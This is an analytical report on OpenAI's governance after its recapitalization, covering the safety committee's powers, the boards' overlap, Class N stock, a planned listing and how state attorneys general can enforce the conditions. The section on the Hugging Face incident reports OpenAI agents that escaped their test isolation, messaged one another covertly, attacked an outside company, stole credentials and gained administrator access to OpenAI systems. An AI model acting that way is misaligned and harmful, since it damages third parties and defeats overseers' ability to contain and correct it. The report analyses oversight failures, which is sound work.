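Serving on both boards is less of a legal problem here than elsewhere in OpenAI's structure, because the mission-only rule also covers the PBC's directors on safety and security. Members therefore do not have to switch between conflicting duties. However, someone who has just approved a sales target at the PBC may still be slow to halt the product that the target depends on.

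Not For Private Gain said in November 2025 that the Foundation's directors could also favor speed because of its 15-year warrant, which depends on a steep rise in the PBC's share price. This is a modest concern for any single decision, since a three-month delay would hardly affect a target 15 years away. It becomes more serious if the committee has to choose between rapid growth and a long period of restraint.

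### Evidence that the committee uses its powers

The best public evidence is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, and that on many other occasions its questions or requests for more data before the final review had caused a delay. Kolter also reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

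This is sworn evidence that the committee has affected OpenAI's launches. Not For Private Gain found it encouraging and rated OpenAI compliant with paragraph 11. That rating is fair because the paragraph requires the committee to have the power but sets no standard for using it.

The testimony reveals less about the committee's strength. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Some delays may have come before the recapitalization, when refusing the committee would have been harder. Kolter also spoke of requests, whereas paragraph 11 lets the committee give orders. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. A case in which the committee prevailed over managers' strong objections would be better evidence, but no such case is public.

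At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He said the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety," while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization."

Not For Private Gain argued that this description ignores the oversight role OpenAI accepted in the restructuring. Taylor was asked about research staff, and the PBC does do the research, but he also assigned safety to the PBC. A committee of the nonprofit can halt the PBC's releases because the attorneys general did not want to leave safety to the company alone. If Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, thinks of the Foundation mainly as a grant-maker, he may see little need to pay for people who can check the PBC's work.

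### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity testing. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. They also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems.

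The warning signs went back two months. Models in training had found ways to reach the internet without permission. By May, an OpenAI team had also noticed agents communicating with one another, but did not understand how important this was. Staff still let the evaluation continue in late June and resumed it after the server crash in July. OpenAI's software for monitoring the models' written reasoning was not running on these evaluations.

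Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. According to Not For Private Gain, which cites Reuters, OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible only after this, about a week after the attack. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

The committee's relevant power here is its oversight of "processes and practices" in model development. The power to halt a release would not have prevented any of this, because OpenAI was testing models it had not released. Through its oversight, the committee could have asked whether the test environments really isolated the agents, whether monitoring covered every evaluation, and who had to approve a restart after an escape. Whether it asked any of these questions is unknown.

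Only the committee's role in the aftermath is public. OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee the company's investigation of the incident. Not For Private Gain considered this appropriate but noted that outsiders did not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes or taken part in the decisions that followed.

Without the missing facts, we can't tell where oversight failed. If staff never told the committee about the signs in May and June, the main failure was that information didn't reach it. Managers may not have known enough to report anything, since the team that saw the messages missed their significance. If the committee did hear about the escapes and let testing continue on the same terms, the failure was in its own judgment. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, and the case may reveal some of these facts.

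The incident is weaker evidence against the committee than against OpenAI's managers. Part-time directors would not normally decide whether to restart a test server. But models had been escaping their test environments for two months, and one employee acknowledged that "related incidents have been happening for a while." An oversight committee exists to catch patterns like this, and a well-informed one should have known about the incidents before Hugging Face did.

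### Staffing, and OpenAI's response

Critics think the committee lacks the people to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the PBC. The Foundation didn't hire its first full-time staff until March 2026, nearly five months after the recapitalization, and it hired them to work on grants and general operations. It still had no chief executive in September.

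A committee without staff has to rely on the managers it oversees. Those managers choose what to present, and a director with another full-time job may have only a few days to read technical reports that took a large team weeks to produce. Someone working for the committee could follow the testing as it happened, read the raw results and warn members if, for example, nobody had monitored a group of agents.

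Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the PBC to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. *OpenAI Report Card* asserts that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly, but no paragraph says so in those terms.

This is a strong right, and it makes the criticism apply to the Foundation as much as to the PBC. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the paragraph because the Foundation appears short of resources. But the PBC would clearly be in breach only if it had refused a reasonable request, and no such refusal is public. The Foundation's directors may not have asked for help. Borrowing PBC employees would also be an imperfect solution, because they might have to criticize managers who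 will later decide their pay and promotion. The Foundation could avoid this by hiring its own experts, which it should be able to afford with a stake worth close to $200 billion.

OpenAI's response focused on its technical safeguards and the investigation. It called the attack a "warning shot," published a technical report and adopted the stricter controls that led to the August pause. These measures address how the agents escaped and why nobody stopped them sooner, but they don't give the committee more people or a guaranteed flow of information. Christiano's expertise helps the committee question managers, but one more part-time member cannot replace a staff.

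The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded in July its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*, but *OpenAI Report Card* treats the team's dissolution as a fact. The dispute matters to the committee because the evidence it reviews comes from staff like these. OpenAI's head of safety systems had also announced plans to leave, days before the attack.

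In October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni appealed to the committee and two other bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. They warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work openly with outside experts. OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling sensitive information and denies that it fired them for speaking about safety.

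Whichever account of the firings is right, the fear the letter describes would make it harder for the committee to learn about problems, because directors without staff often hear of them from employees who choose to speak up. The committee can demand reports from managers, but it has to know about an incident before it can ask for a report on it.

Outside experts may fill part of the gap. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently examine how well its models behave and how well its safeguards and monitoring work. If they can report directly to the committee, its members will have technical advice that does not depend on OpenAI's managers. If the findings go through the managers first, the committee could again be among the last to hear of a problem.

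## How the Foundation controls the company

The Safety and Security Committee can hold back a model. The Foundation's influence over the rest of OpenAI's business comes from Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. This stock lets it choose the PBC's directors and veto a short list of major changes. These powers are formally strong, but nine of the 11 people who would use them also sit on the PBC's board, and the Foundation's board can give up the stock.

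### Class N stock and its vetoes

Paragraph 2 of the California Department of Justice's memorandum gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors. The board can also remove them, and the memorandum does not require it to have a reason. OpenAI says the board can replace directors "at any time."

Class N stock is separate from the ordinary shares that make up the Foundation's financial stake. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) noted that the Foundation could sell its ordinary shares and still control the PBC's board. Aguilar and Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations that has criticized the restructuring.

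Paragraph 7 adds the vetoes. While the Foundation holds the Class N stock, the PBC needs its written approval to:

1. amend the PBC's corporate governance guidelines;
2. amend Article III of the PBC's certificate, which contains the mission;
3. agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or sell material assets;
4. issue more Class N stock;
5. create other stock that can vote in the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B stock;
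6. change the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

In startup financing, a "deemed liquidation event" is usually a merger or sale in which the existing owners lose control. The memorandum leaves the details to other documents.

The Foundation's veto over Article III covers the mission-only rule as well as the mission sentence, so the PBC's directors and investors cannot repeal that rule on their own.

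The last three vetoes protect the Foundation's power to appoint directors. For example, if an investor offered the PBC $50 billion for new shares and the right to elect two directors, the PBC could not accept without the Foundation's approval, because it would have to create new voting stock. The Foundation could approve the deal, reject it, or offer to appoint two people the investor likes while keeping the right to remove them.

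The PBC may issue Class B stock in an acquisition, and authorize more of it, without the Foundation's approval. This exception is hard to interpret because the memorandum does not explain why Class B needs it when only the Foundation appoints directors.

The six vetoes cover changes to the company's structure but not most of its ordinary business. Paragraph 7 does not require the PBC to get approval to choose a chief executive, set prices, borrow money or put advertisements in ChatGPT. If the Foundation dislikes such a decision, it has to persuade the PBC's directors or replace them. Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit could have made the decision itself.

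### How other stockholders can remove directors

Other stockholders cannot appoint directors, but they can remove them. Removal takes a two-thirds vote of the stockholders, according to Not For Private Gain, which cites Article V of the PBC's certificate. Stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve-month period.

The PBC's board has nine directors, and stockholders can remove at most three a year. If they removed three in January 2027, the Foundation would appoint the replacements, and the stockholders would have to wait until January 2028 to remove three more. Removing all nine original directors would take them until January 2029, while the Foundation could do it in one meeting.

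Stockholders would also struggle to win a removal vote that the Foundation opposed. The Foundation held 26 percent of the shares at closing. If each share carries one vote and removal requires two-thirds of all shares, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it. Microsoft's 27 percent would be essential, because the remaining holders had only 47 percent.

The Foundation's ability to protect directors from removal shrinks as its share of the company does. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Not For Private Gain calculated that the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3 percent if all of that money bought new shares. Stockholders could then remove a director with about 86 percent of the other shares. OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies give the US government a 5 percent stake, but it has not said whether its own contribution would come from new shares or from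 the Foundation's. If the Foundation sold all its ordinary shares, it would keep its Class N powers but have no votes to protect its directors from removal.

Not For Private Gain warns that investors could remove directors they consider too focused on the mission. Stockholders would struggle to take over the company this way, because the Foundation chooses every successor and the memorandum does not stop it from reappointing a director they removed. They could more easily use the power to pressure one or two directors. Even then, a director removed from the PBC's board would keep any seat on the Foundation's board, where stockholders have no vote.

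### How the Foundation could give up control

If the Foundation gave up its Class N Common Stock, it would lose all six vetoes and its rights to appoint and remove directors at once. Paragraph 2 begins "So long as the NFP [the Foundation] holds Class N Common Stock," and paragraph 7 has a similar condition. The memorandum leaves the decision whether to give up the stock, "if ever," to the Foundation's board.

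The memorandum does not require the Foundation to keep the stock for a minimum period or set a price for giving it up. It does require the Foundation to notify California's attorney general before consenting to a change of control. The main restraint is the directors' duty to the mission. To give up control, they would need a reason why humanity would be better off without the Foundation in charge.

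The Foundation's board could probably find a justification for selling the stock that lets it choose the PBC's board. If investors offered $200 billion for the stock during a financial crisis, the directors could argue that the money would pay for far more safety research than they could bring about by keeping that power. Not For Private Gain rejected that kind of trade in 2025, arguing that money could not replace control over a leading AI company. The memorandum does not settle whether such a trade would be justified.

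If the Foundation no longer had its Class N stock, some safeguards would remain, at least for a time. The memorandum does not tie the Safety and Security Committee's approval right to that stock. The mission-only rule would stay in the PBC's certificate until someone amended it, but the Foundation could no longer veto the amendment. If the PBC ignored the committee, the Foundation would have to sue over a contract, because it could no longer replace the directors.

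### Who sits on the two boards

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Zico Kolter also joined the PBC's board. OpenAI said it shared directors so that the mission and commercial success would advance together and "to avoid fragmented governance." This makes some sense, because directors who serve on both boards see the PBC's plans as they develop, while a separate Foundation board would know the company mainly through what its managers chose to report.

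The attorneys general accepted the overlap but required OpenAI to reduce it slightly. Under paragraph 14 of the California memorandum, OpenAI had one year, until 28 October 2026, to ensure that at least one "current" Foundation director besides the committee's chair served only on the Foundation's board.

OpenAI first increased the overlap between the boards of the Foundation and the company. On 21 July 2026, the Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American financial company BNY, would join both. The announcement emphasized their experience in finance, technology and philanthropy. Vince is a former chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, but neither he nor Vélez has a background in AI safety. Quartz (2026) connected the appointments to OpenAI's preparations for a public listing.

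The OpenAI Foundation then appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the Safety and Security Committee on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline. He is also a nonvoting observer on the PBC's board. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on aligning AI with human intentions, then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises a US government center that evaluates AI models, but will stay out of its model evaluations and any of its work that concerns OpenAI.

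The last column of the table lists the business ties that Not For Private Gain and *OpenAI Report Card* have criticized.

| Foundation director | On the PBC's board | Business tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | OpenAI's chief executive; invests in its partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy |
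| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, a major customer; owns shares in the chip maker Cerebras |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers |
| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs BNY, a customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
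| Zico Kolter | Observer only | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | Observer only | None listed |

*OpenAI Report Card* concluded that Christiano's appointment "just barely" met the requirement and looked like public relations after the Hugging Face attack. The timing supports that suspicion, but whatever OpenAI's motive, Christiano has the expertise the committee most needed.

The word "current" raises a legal doubt about whether Christiano's appointment counts. If it means a director who was in office when OpenAI signed the memorandum, Taylor or another director on both boards had to leave the PBC's board. OpenAI seems to have expected this, since it wrote that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means anyone in office at the deadline, Christiano qualifies. The Delaware Department of Justice described its own condition more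 loosely, as at least two Foundation directors who do not serve on the PBC's board, and Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies that.

The number of people serving on both boards rose from seven to nine. It would have fallen to six if an existing director had left the PBC's board to comply.

### Whether the overlap makes control empty

Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that if the directors on both boards are loyal primarily to the PBC, the Foundation's power to hire and fire is "effectively meaningless." That power would then mainly strengthen the directors against large stockholders such as Microsoft. The coalition cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover by Elon Musk. Such rights could protect the mission from investors, but they could also shield the current leadership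 from any challenge.

The PBC's nine directors also sit on the Foundation's 11-member board, so if everyone votes the same way on both boards, the Foundation can overrule the PBC only when the PBC's directors are almost evenly divided. Suppose the PBC's board approves a business plan by six to three, and the three dissenters, who believe it betrays the mission, ask the Foundation's board to replace the six. If Kolter and Christiano, the two Foundation-only directors, agree with them, they have five votes out of 11, one short of a majority. Had the PBC's board split five to four, the same two directors would have given the dissenters a majority of six to five.

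But some directors' legal duties should lead them to vote differently on the two boards. On the PBC's board, the six who sit on both could properly give weight to stockholders' profits, unless the plan raised a safety or security issue. On the Foundation's board, they owe their duty to the mission and its beneficiaries, so a director might accept the plan as a member of the PBC's board and object to it as a member of the Foundation's. This is the best reply to the charge that the Foundation has no real control. Changing sides would be hard, however, because the director would be voting to remove a group that included him or her.

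Paragraph 21 of the memorandum supports the reply by requiring directors who serve on both boards to attend annual training on their duties to each. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training. An employee of the PBC is an odd choice to teach directors when to act against the PBC's interests, though the outside lawyers may help. The paragraph also describes the training as ensuring that directors' duties "are to the mission, not to private or other interests," which is wrong for most of the PBC board's decisions. Training can remind directors which role they are in, but it cannot give them a reason to use the Foundation's powers.

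Paragraph 15 requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship "that could compromise their judgment." Someone can meet this test and still sit on the boards of both the PBC and the Foundation.

Even as a check on business ties, the rule depends on who applies it, and the memorandum leaves that to the PBC's own board. At least five of the nine directors must be independent. If only working for OpenAI disqualifies a director, eight are independent, because Altman is the only one who works there. If all the ties in the table also disqualify directors, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman are independent, and OpenAI is in breach. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the paragraph.

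Owning shares in one of OpenAI's suppliers is a clearer conflict of interest than running a bank that buys ChatGPT subscriptions. The bank wants good, cheap service, and its chief executive gains little if OpenAI's share price rises. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, while Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally owned shares in Cerebras. The critics call this part of a pattern of self-dealing. Whether the contract was improper depends on who negotiated and approved it.

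Paragraph 16 is meant to help with such cases. It requires conflict of interest policies and three committees of the PBC's board, made up only of independent members, to oversee audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committees existed, and OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict policy. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which directors OpenAI would exclude from a vote on Cerebras.

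### Access to staff, models and research

Under paragraph 13, the PBC must provide the Foundation with free resources, including access to advanced research, intellectual property, AI models and employees. The PBC cannot end the services agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

Suppose the Foundation wants 20 PBC researchers and an unreleased model for a year to look for new antibiotics, and the PBC replies that it needs both for a product launch. Both sides must act reasonably and intend to advance the Foundation's mission, so the PBC can dispute the numbers, but the Foundation's board makes the final decision. The Foundation could not publish the model's code, because access to research and intellectual property must preserve the value of that research and property.

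The overlap between the boards weakens this right too. Nine of the directors who would settle a dispute over the researchers also want the PBC's launch to succeed, so they may prefer not to ask for much.

The Foundation's resources can also benefit the PBC. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain observed that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to contribute from their for-profit companies. If the PBC would otherwise have paid, the Foundation in effect saved the PBC's stockholders money. The published terms require the PBC to support the Foundation but contain no specific rule against the Foundation paying the PBC's expenses.

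### The warrant and the incentive to grow

The Foundation's warrant expires in 2040 and pays off only if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold by then. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive more shares the further the price is above that target, but has not disclosed how many.

The PBC was worth about $500 billion at closing, so a tenfold rise in its share price would make it worth about $5 trillion, or more if it issues new shares in the meantime. The price would have to grow by almost 17 percent a year.

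Not For Private Gain objected that the warrant rewards speed, describing the target as a tenfold increase "within 15 years." But OpenAI says the price is measured when the warrant expires in 2040. On those terms, a company that grew slowly until 2035 and quickly afterward would earn the Foundation as much as one that reached the same price in 2030 and stayed there.

That only partly answers the objection, because a long pause in AI development could still prevent the company from reaching the target. A warrant also encourages its holder to take risks when the share price is near the threshold. If the share price were nine times its starting value in 2039, the Foundation would receive nothing from the warrant unless the price rose further, and would lose nothing on it if the price collapsed. A risky product launch would therefore look more attractive to the Foundation than to an ordinary stockholder,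 although the Foundation's 26 percent stake would also lose value if the launch went badly.

The nonprofit's old right to profits above the caps created a similar incentive, but at that time its directors had to put the mission first in every decision. Money from the warrant would also go to a charity rather than to the directors personally. A director who remembers what the money is for has little reason to endanger the mission to get more of it. The incentive is more worrying when combined with the board overlap, because the same people also hear from investors who want growth for its own sake.

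### After a public listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a public listing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quoted the company as saying that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company." In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026). In November, Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) narrows the date to the first half of that year but names no source.

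These statements are about timing. The June filing is confidential, so investors cannot read how it describes the Class N stock. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers over directors and the committee's contractual rights would both remain in force after a listing.

The memorandum suggests that the Foundation would keep control of the PBC after a public listing. Paragraph 2 ties control to holding Class N stock and makes no exception for a listed company. A listing is not one of the six actions that need the Foundation's approval, so the PBC could sell ordinary shares to the public without it. But the Foundation would have to agree if the listing involved rearranging the share classes or letting public investors elect some directors. Not For Private Gain calls for the Foundation to publish any such approval.

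The Foundation's board could weaken its own control of the company to make the shares easier to sell. Nine of the directors making that decision would also be responsible for the success of the sale.

A listing would also make it much easier for stockholders to sue the PBC's directors over how they balance profit and mission. Before a listing, stockholders need 2 percent of the shares to sue, which is worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. After a listing, $2 million worth would be enough. The lower threshold would apply both to investors who care about the mission and to those who think the board gives it too much weight.

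EyesOnOpenAI fears that investors will not understand what they are buying, and in a letter it asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose each governance risk and its possible cost. Aguilar and Bracy warn that a clash between the mission and stockholders' returns could hurt ordinary investors. They also warn that a court could order the PBC to give the Foundation more shares, because no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation's stake was a fair exchange. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the Foundation's board, which approved the terms unanimously. This only partly answers the criticism, because advice to a board is not a published valuation.

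Aguilar and Bracy treat the Foundation's control as strong enough to cost investors money, while Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it may have little effect in practice. Both can be right, because the powers belong to whoever sits on the Foundation's board. The present directors may never use those powers against the PBC, but a different board could do so while someone who bought shares in 2027 still owns them.

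## How the attorneys general can enforce the conditions

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are almost the only outsiders who can force the Foundation's directors to use their powers against the PBC. The October 2025 conditions entitle the two officials to advance notice, regular meetings and a public annual report, but not a veto, so an official who wants to stop a decision has to go to court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, but for unfair competition and public nuisance, claims it could have brought without the October 2025 agreement.

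### A contract in California and a decision in Delaware

The memorandum that the California Department of Justice negotiated is a contract between the attorney general, acting for the people of California, and OpenAI, Inc., now the Foundation. Paragraph 24 sends disputes about it to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both parties accepted that court's authority. The Foundation would therefore struggle to argue that only a Delaware court may hear such a dispute.

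The contract has no expiry date. Under paragraph 27, it ends only if both parties agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own and a new attorney general would inherit it. But a future attorney general and the Foundation could agree to end it at any time, and the text does not require them to tell the public first.

The memorandum lists no penalties. If OpenAI broke a condition, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, would probably ask the court to order the Foundation to comply. Under paragraph 22, he agreed not to object to the deal on the understanding that OpenAI had left out no material fact and that the terms were financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. If that turned out to be false, he could also argue that his agreement no longer held. This argument gets harder to use as time passes, because investors have since put billions of dollars into the new structure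 and a judge would be far more willing to enforce the conditions than to unwind the deal.

Paragraph 25 limits what California can enforce by making the written memorandum the whole agreement. Bonta can't sue to enforce a promise an OpenAI lawyer made in the negotiations if it isn't in the memorandum, but he could still use a false statement of fact under paragraph 22.

A more serious difficulty is that the PBC is not a named party. Many of the conditions describe what "the PBC will" do, and the PBC could argue that it never agreed to them. The Foundation cannot make that argument because it made the promises, and it has the power to replace the PBC's directors. California's most natural claim would ask the court to order the Foundation to use that power.

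Delaware's document is formally a decision by Kathy Jennings, the state's attorney general. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she secured OpenAI's commitments as a condition of issuing her Statement of No Objection. If OpenAI broke one of them, she could argue that the basis for her decision no longer held. She could also argue that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duty to the charity by letting OpenAI break a promise to the state.

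California's and Delaware's conditions are nearly the same. Not For Private Gain compared them paragraph by paragraph in September 2026 and found only two California conditions without a Delaware counterpart: the promise to keep both headquarters in California and a paragraph on charitable assets held there. Delaware's conditions also include the notice, the meetings, the annual report and the paid experts.

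California has the simpler lawsuit because it has a signed contract and an agreed court. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings's advantage is that the Foundation and the PBC are both Delaware corporations. Even the California memorandum defines the Foundation directors' duties by reference to Delaware law, so a San Francisco judge would have to apply that law to decide whether the directors had met them.

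### Notice, meetings and paid experts

Under paragraph 19 of the California memorandum, the Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

1. a change of control of the PBC;
2. a change to the PBC's mission as its certificate states it;
3. an amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces the rights of the Class N stock;
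4. a move of either headquarters out of California.

The notice must include all the material facts. If it doesn't, it does not count as filed and the 21 days do not start. A notice that arrives at 5:30 p.m. on a Friday counts from Monday. The attorney general may ask for more information, which OpenAI must provide promptly.

The notice is useful mainly because three weeks is enough time to ask a judge for an order blocking the change. No paragraph gives the attorney general the power to approve or reject the proposal, although paragraph 20 refers to the cost of "making the determination," as if he were going to rule on it.

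The list also has a gap. The Foundation's veto protects the mission-only rule, but the notice requirement covers only a change to "the PBC mission." If the Foundation agreed to delete that rule and leave the mission sentence alone, it could argue that it owed California no notice. The deletion would still contradict paragraph 8, which provides that the certificate contains the rule, so Bonta could sue once he found out. Certificates are public filings, but he might not find out until after the change took effect.

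Paragraph 18 requires senior PBC staff to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI has to help set an agenda and provide "timely information about its operations." The paragraph doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee, which is odd given how much the attorneys general cared about it. The committee's chair could attend but isn't required to. Not For Private Gain found that nothing about the frequency or content of the meetings was public.

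The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, but only to review one of the changes on the notice list. He can't, for example, charge OpenAI for specialists to work out why its agents escaped from a test environment. The Foundation, a charity, can easily afford the reviews, but it would have made more sense to charge the PBC, whose proposals will usually be the reason for them.

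### Charity law and section 367

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations gives the attorneys general no role in enforcing the PBC's duty to balance profit against its mission. Under Section 367, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over that duty, and the minimum is 2 percent of the shares while OpenAI remains private. Few holders meet that minimum on their own, but Microsoft and the Foundation do. The Foundation has the strongest reason to enforce the mission, but nine of its 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board and would be voting to sue themselves.

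The threshold applies to lawsuits about how directors balance interests. The mission-only rule comes from the PBC's certificate and forbids this balancing, so a stockholder with too few shares to meet the threshold might still be able to sue over a breach. No court has considered this. Few investors would want to sue, since they would be asking directors to disregard investors' interests.

The attorneys general have to work through the Foundation instead, using their power to supervise charities. Not For Private Gain described in November 2025 how this power reaches the company. In principle, an attorney general can intervene if the Foundation's directors appoint people who undermine the mission or fail to remove them, or if the Safety and Security Committee allows a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. Jennings and Bonta had taken a similar position in their September 2025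 letter to the board, which MLex quoted.

If the PBC's directors released a model early to meet a sales target and people were hurt, Jennings could not sue them for balancing sales against safety badly. She could sue the Foundation's directors for leaving them in office, but she would have to prove that doing so was disloyal or careless. The Foundation's directors would have a good defense if they had investigated, taken advice and concluded that the PBC's board made an honest mistake, but a much weaker one if they had never asked what happened.

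Not For Private Gain suggested that the new arrangement might produce more supervision than the old one, although it covers less of the business. Before October 2025, no agreement required OpenAI to report to the attorneys general. Now they have specific promises to check and scheduled meetings for doing so. The expectation of more supervision was reasonable in November 2025, but later events give it less support. Within a year, Bonta's office had to use subpoenas to find out about safety incidents at OpenAI, even though the company's executives were supposed to meet with the office every quarter.

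### An attempt to reword the mission

Suppose in 2027 the PBC's managers want to replace the mission in Article III with "to build AI products that improve people's lives." The new sentence would suit a consumer business, and it drops AGI and "all of humanity." Several groups would have a say, but only three of them could stop the change without a lawsuit.

| Who | Part in the change | Way to stop it |
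|---|---|---|
| The PBC's board | Proposes the amendment | Decline to propose it |
| The PBC's stockholders | Ordinarily vote on amendments | Vote against it |
| The Foundation's board | Must approve in writing | Refuse |
| California's attorney general | Receives 21 days' notice before the Foundation approves | Persuade a court |
| Delaware's attorney general | Also receives advance notice | Persuade a court |
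| Employees, users, rivals and the public | None | Ask an attorney general to act |

If the Foundation refused, the matter would end there. If it was inclined to agree, it would have to send both attorneys general the proposed wording and the reasons for it. Bonta could hire a corporate lawyer at the Foundation's expense, ask for the papers that went to the board, and sue before the three weeks ran out.

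Bonta's best argument would be paragraph 3, under which the PBC's mission "will be identical" to the Foundation's. A change to one but not the other breaks that promise. OpenAI could reply that paragraph 19 requires notice of a change to the PBC's mission, which would be pointless if the memorandum forbade every change. Bonta's answer would be that the parties could agree to a correction or a joint update, and the notice lets him check beforehand whether the two missions would still match. That seems the better reading, since it gives both paragraphs an effect.

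OpenAI could avoid the argument by first changing the Foundation's mission, which does not require 21 days' notice, and then copying the new sentence into the PBC's certificate. The missions would be identical again, so paragraph 3 might not help California. Delaware would be better placed, because its condition refers to the Foundation's mission at the time of the deal. Both attorneys general could also rely on charity law. The Foundation would then have to explain why ensuring that AGI benefits humanity was no longer a worthwhile purpose, which few boards would want to do in public.

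If the Foundation approved the new wording without telling anyone, California would have its easiest case. A judge would only need to compare the date of the approval with the date of the notice. The remedy is less certain, since the judge might cancel the amendment or merely order the Foundation to give notice late.

Stockholders would be of little help. Once the new sentence took effect, they could sue under section 367 only over how directors balanced the new benefit, and a company that sells popular AI products could easily show that it was building products people like.

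### Two reviews by critics

The memorandum does not require the attorney general to publish an assessment of OpenAI's compliance. Two groups of critics have published their own.

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review is the more careful one. Its five signatories come from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal advocacy group, and Encode AI, which campaigns on AI policy. They regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, so they are not neutral, but they rated each of 20 conditions separately and gave reasons.

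| Rating, September 2026 | Number | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; control through Class N stock; identical missions; publication of the charter; the safety committee's power to halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Foundation directors' duties; charitable assets in California; the Foundation's vetoes; the safety committee's place and approval right; its chair's independence and access; meetings with the attorneys general; 21 days' notice; directors' training |
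| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers and others |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | The mission-only rule; free staff and resources for the Foundation; a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict of interest policies and independent board committees |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board; the annual report |

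The coalition found no definite breach, but for eight conditions this means only that it saw no sign of one. Outsiders could confirm compliance with only five of the 20 conditions. Four of those concern where OpenAI has its offices, who holds some stock, and what two published texts contain, while confirmation of the fifth rests on trial testimony. Since September, Paul Christiano's appointment has arguably met the condition on a second Foundation director.

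The coalition's rating on teenagers is harsh given the text of paragraph 12, which says OpenAI "will continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teens and others. OpenAI has done that by introducing parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The coalition marked it down because Florida's attorney general and some child safety experts consider them inadequate. The measures may well be inadequate, but paragraph 12 sets no standard of adequacy. I think the real problem is that the condition is badly written, since OpenAI can meet it while continuing to do harm.

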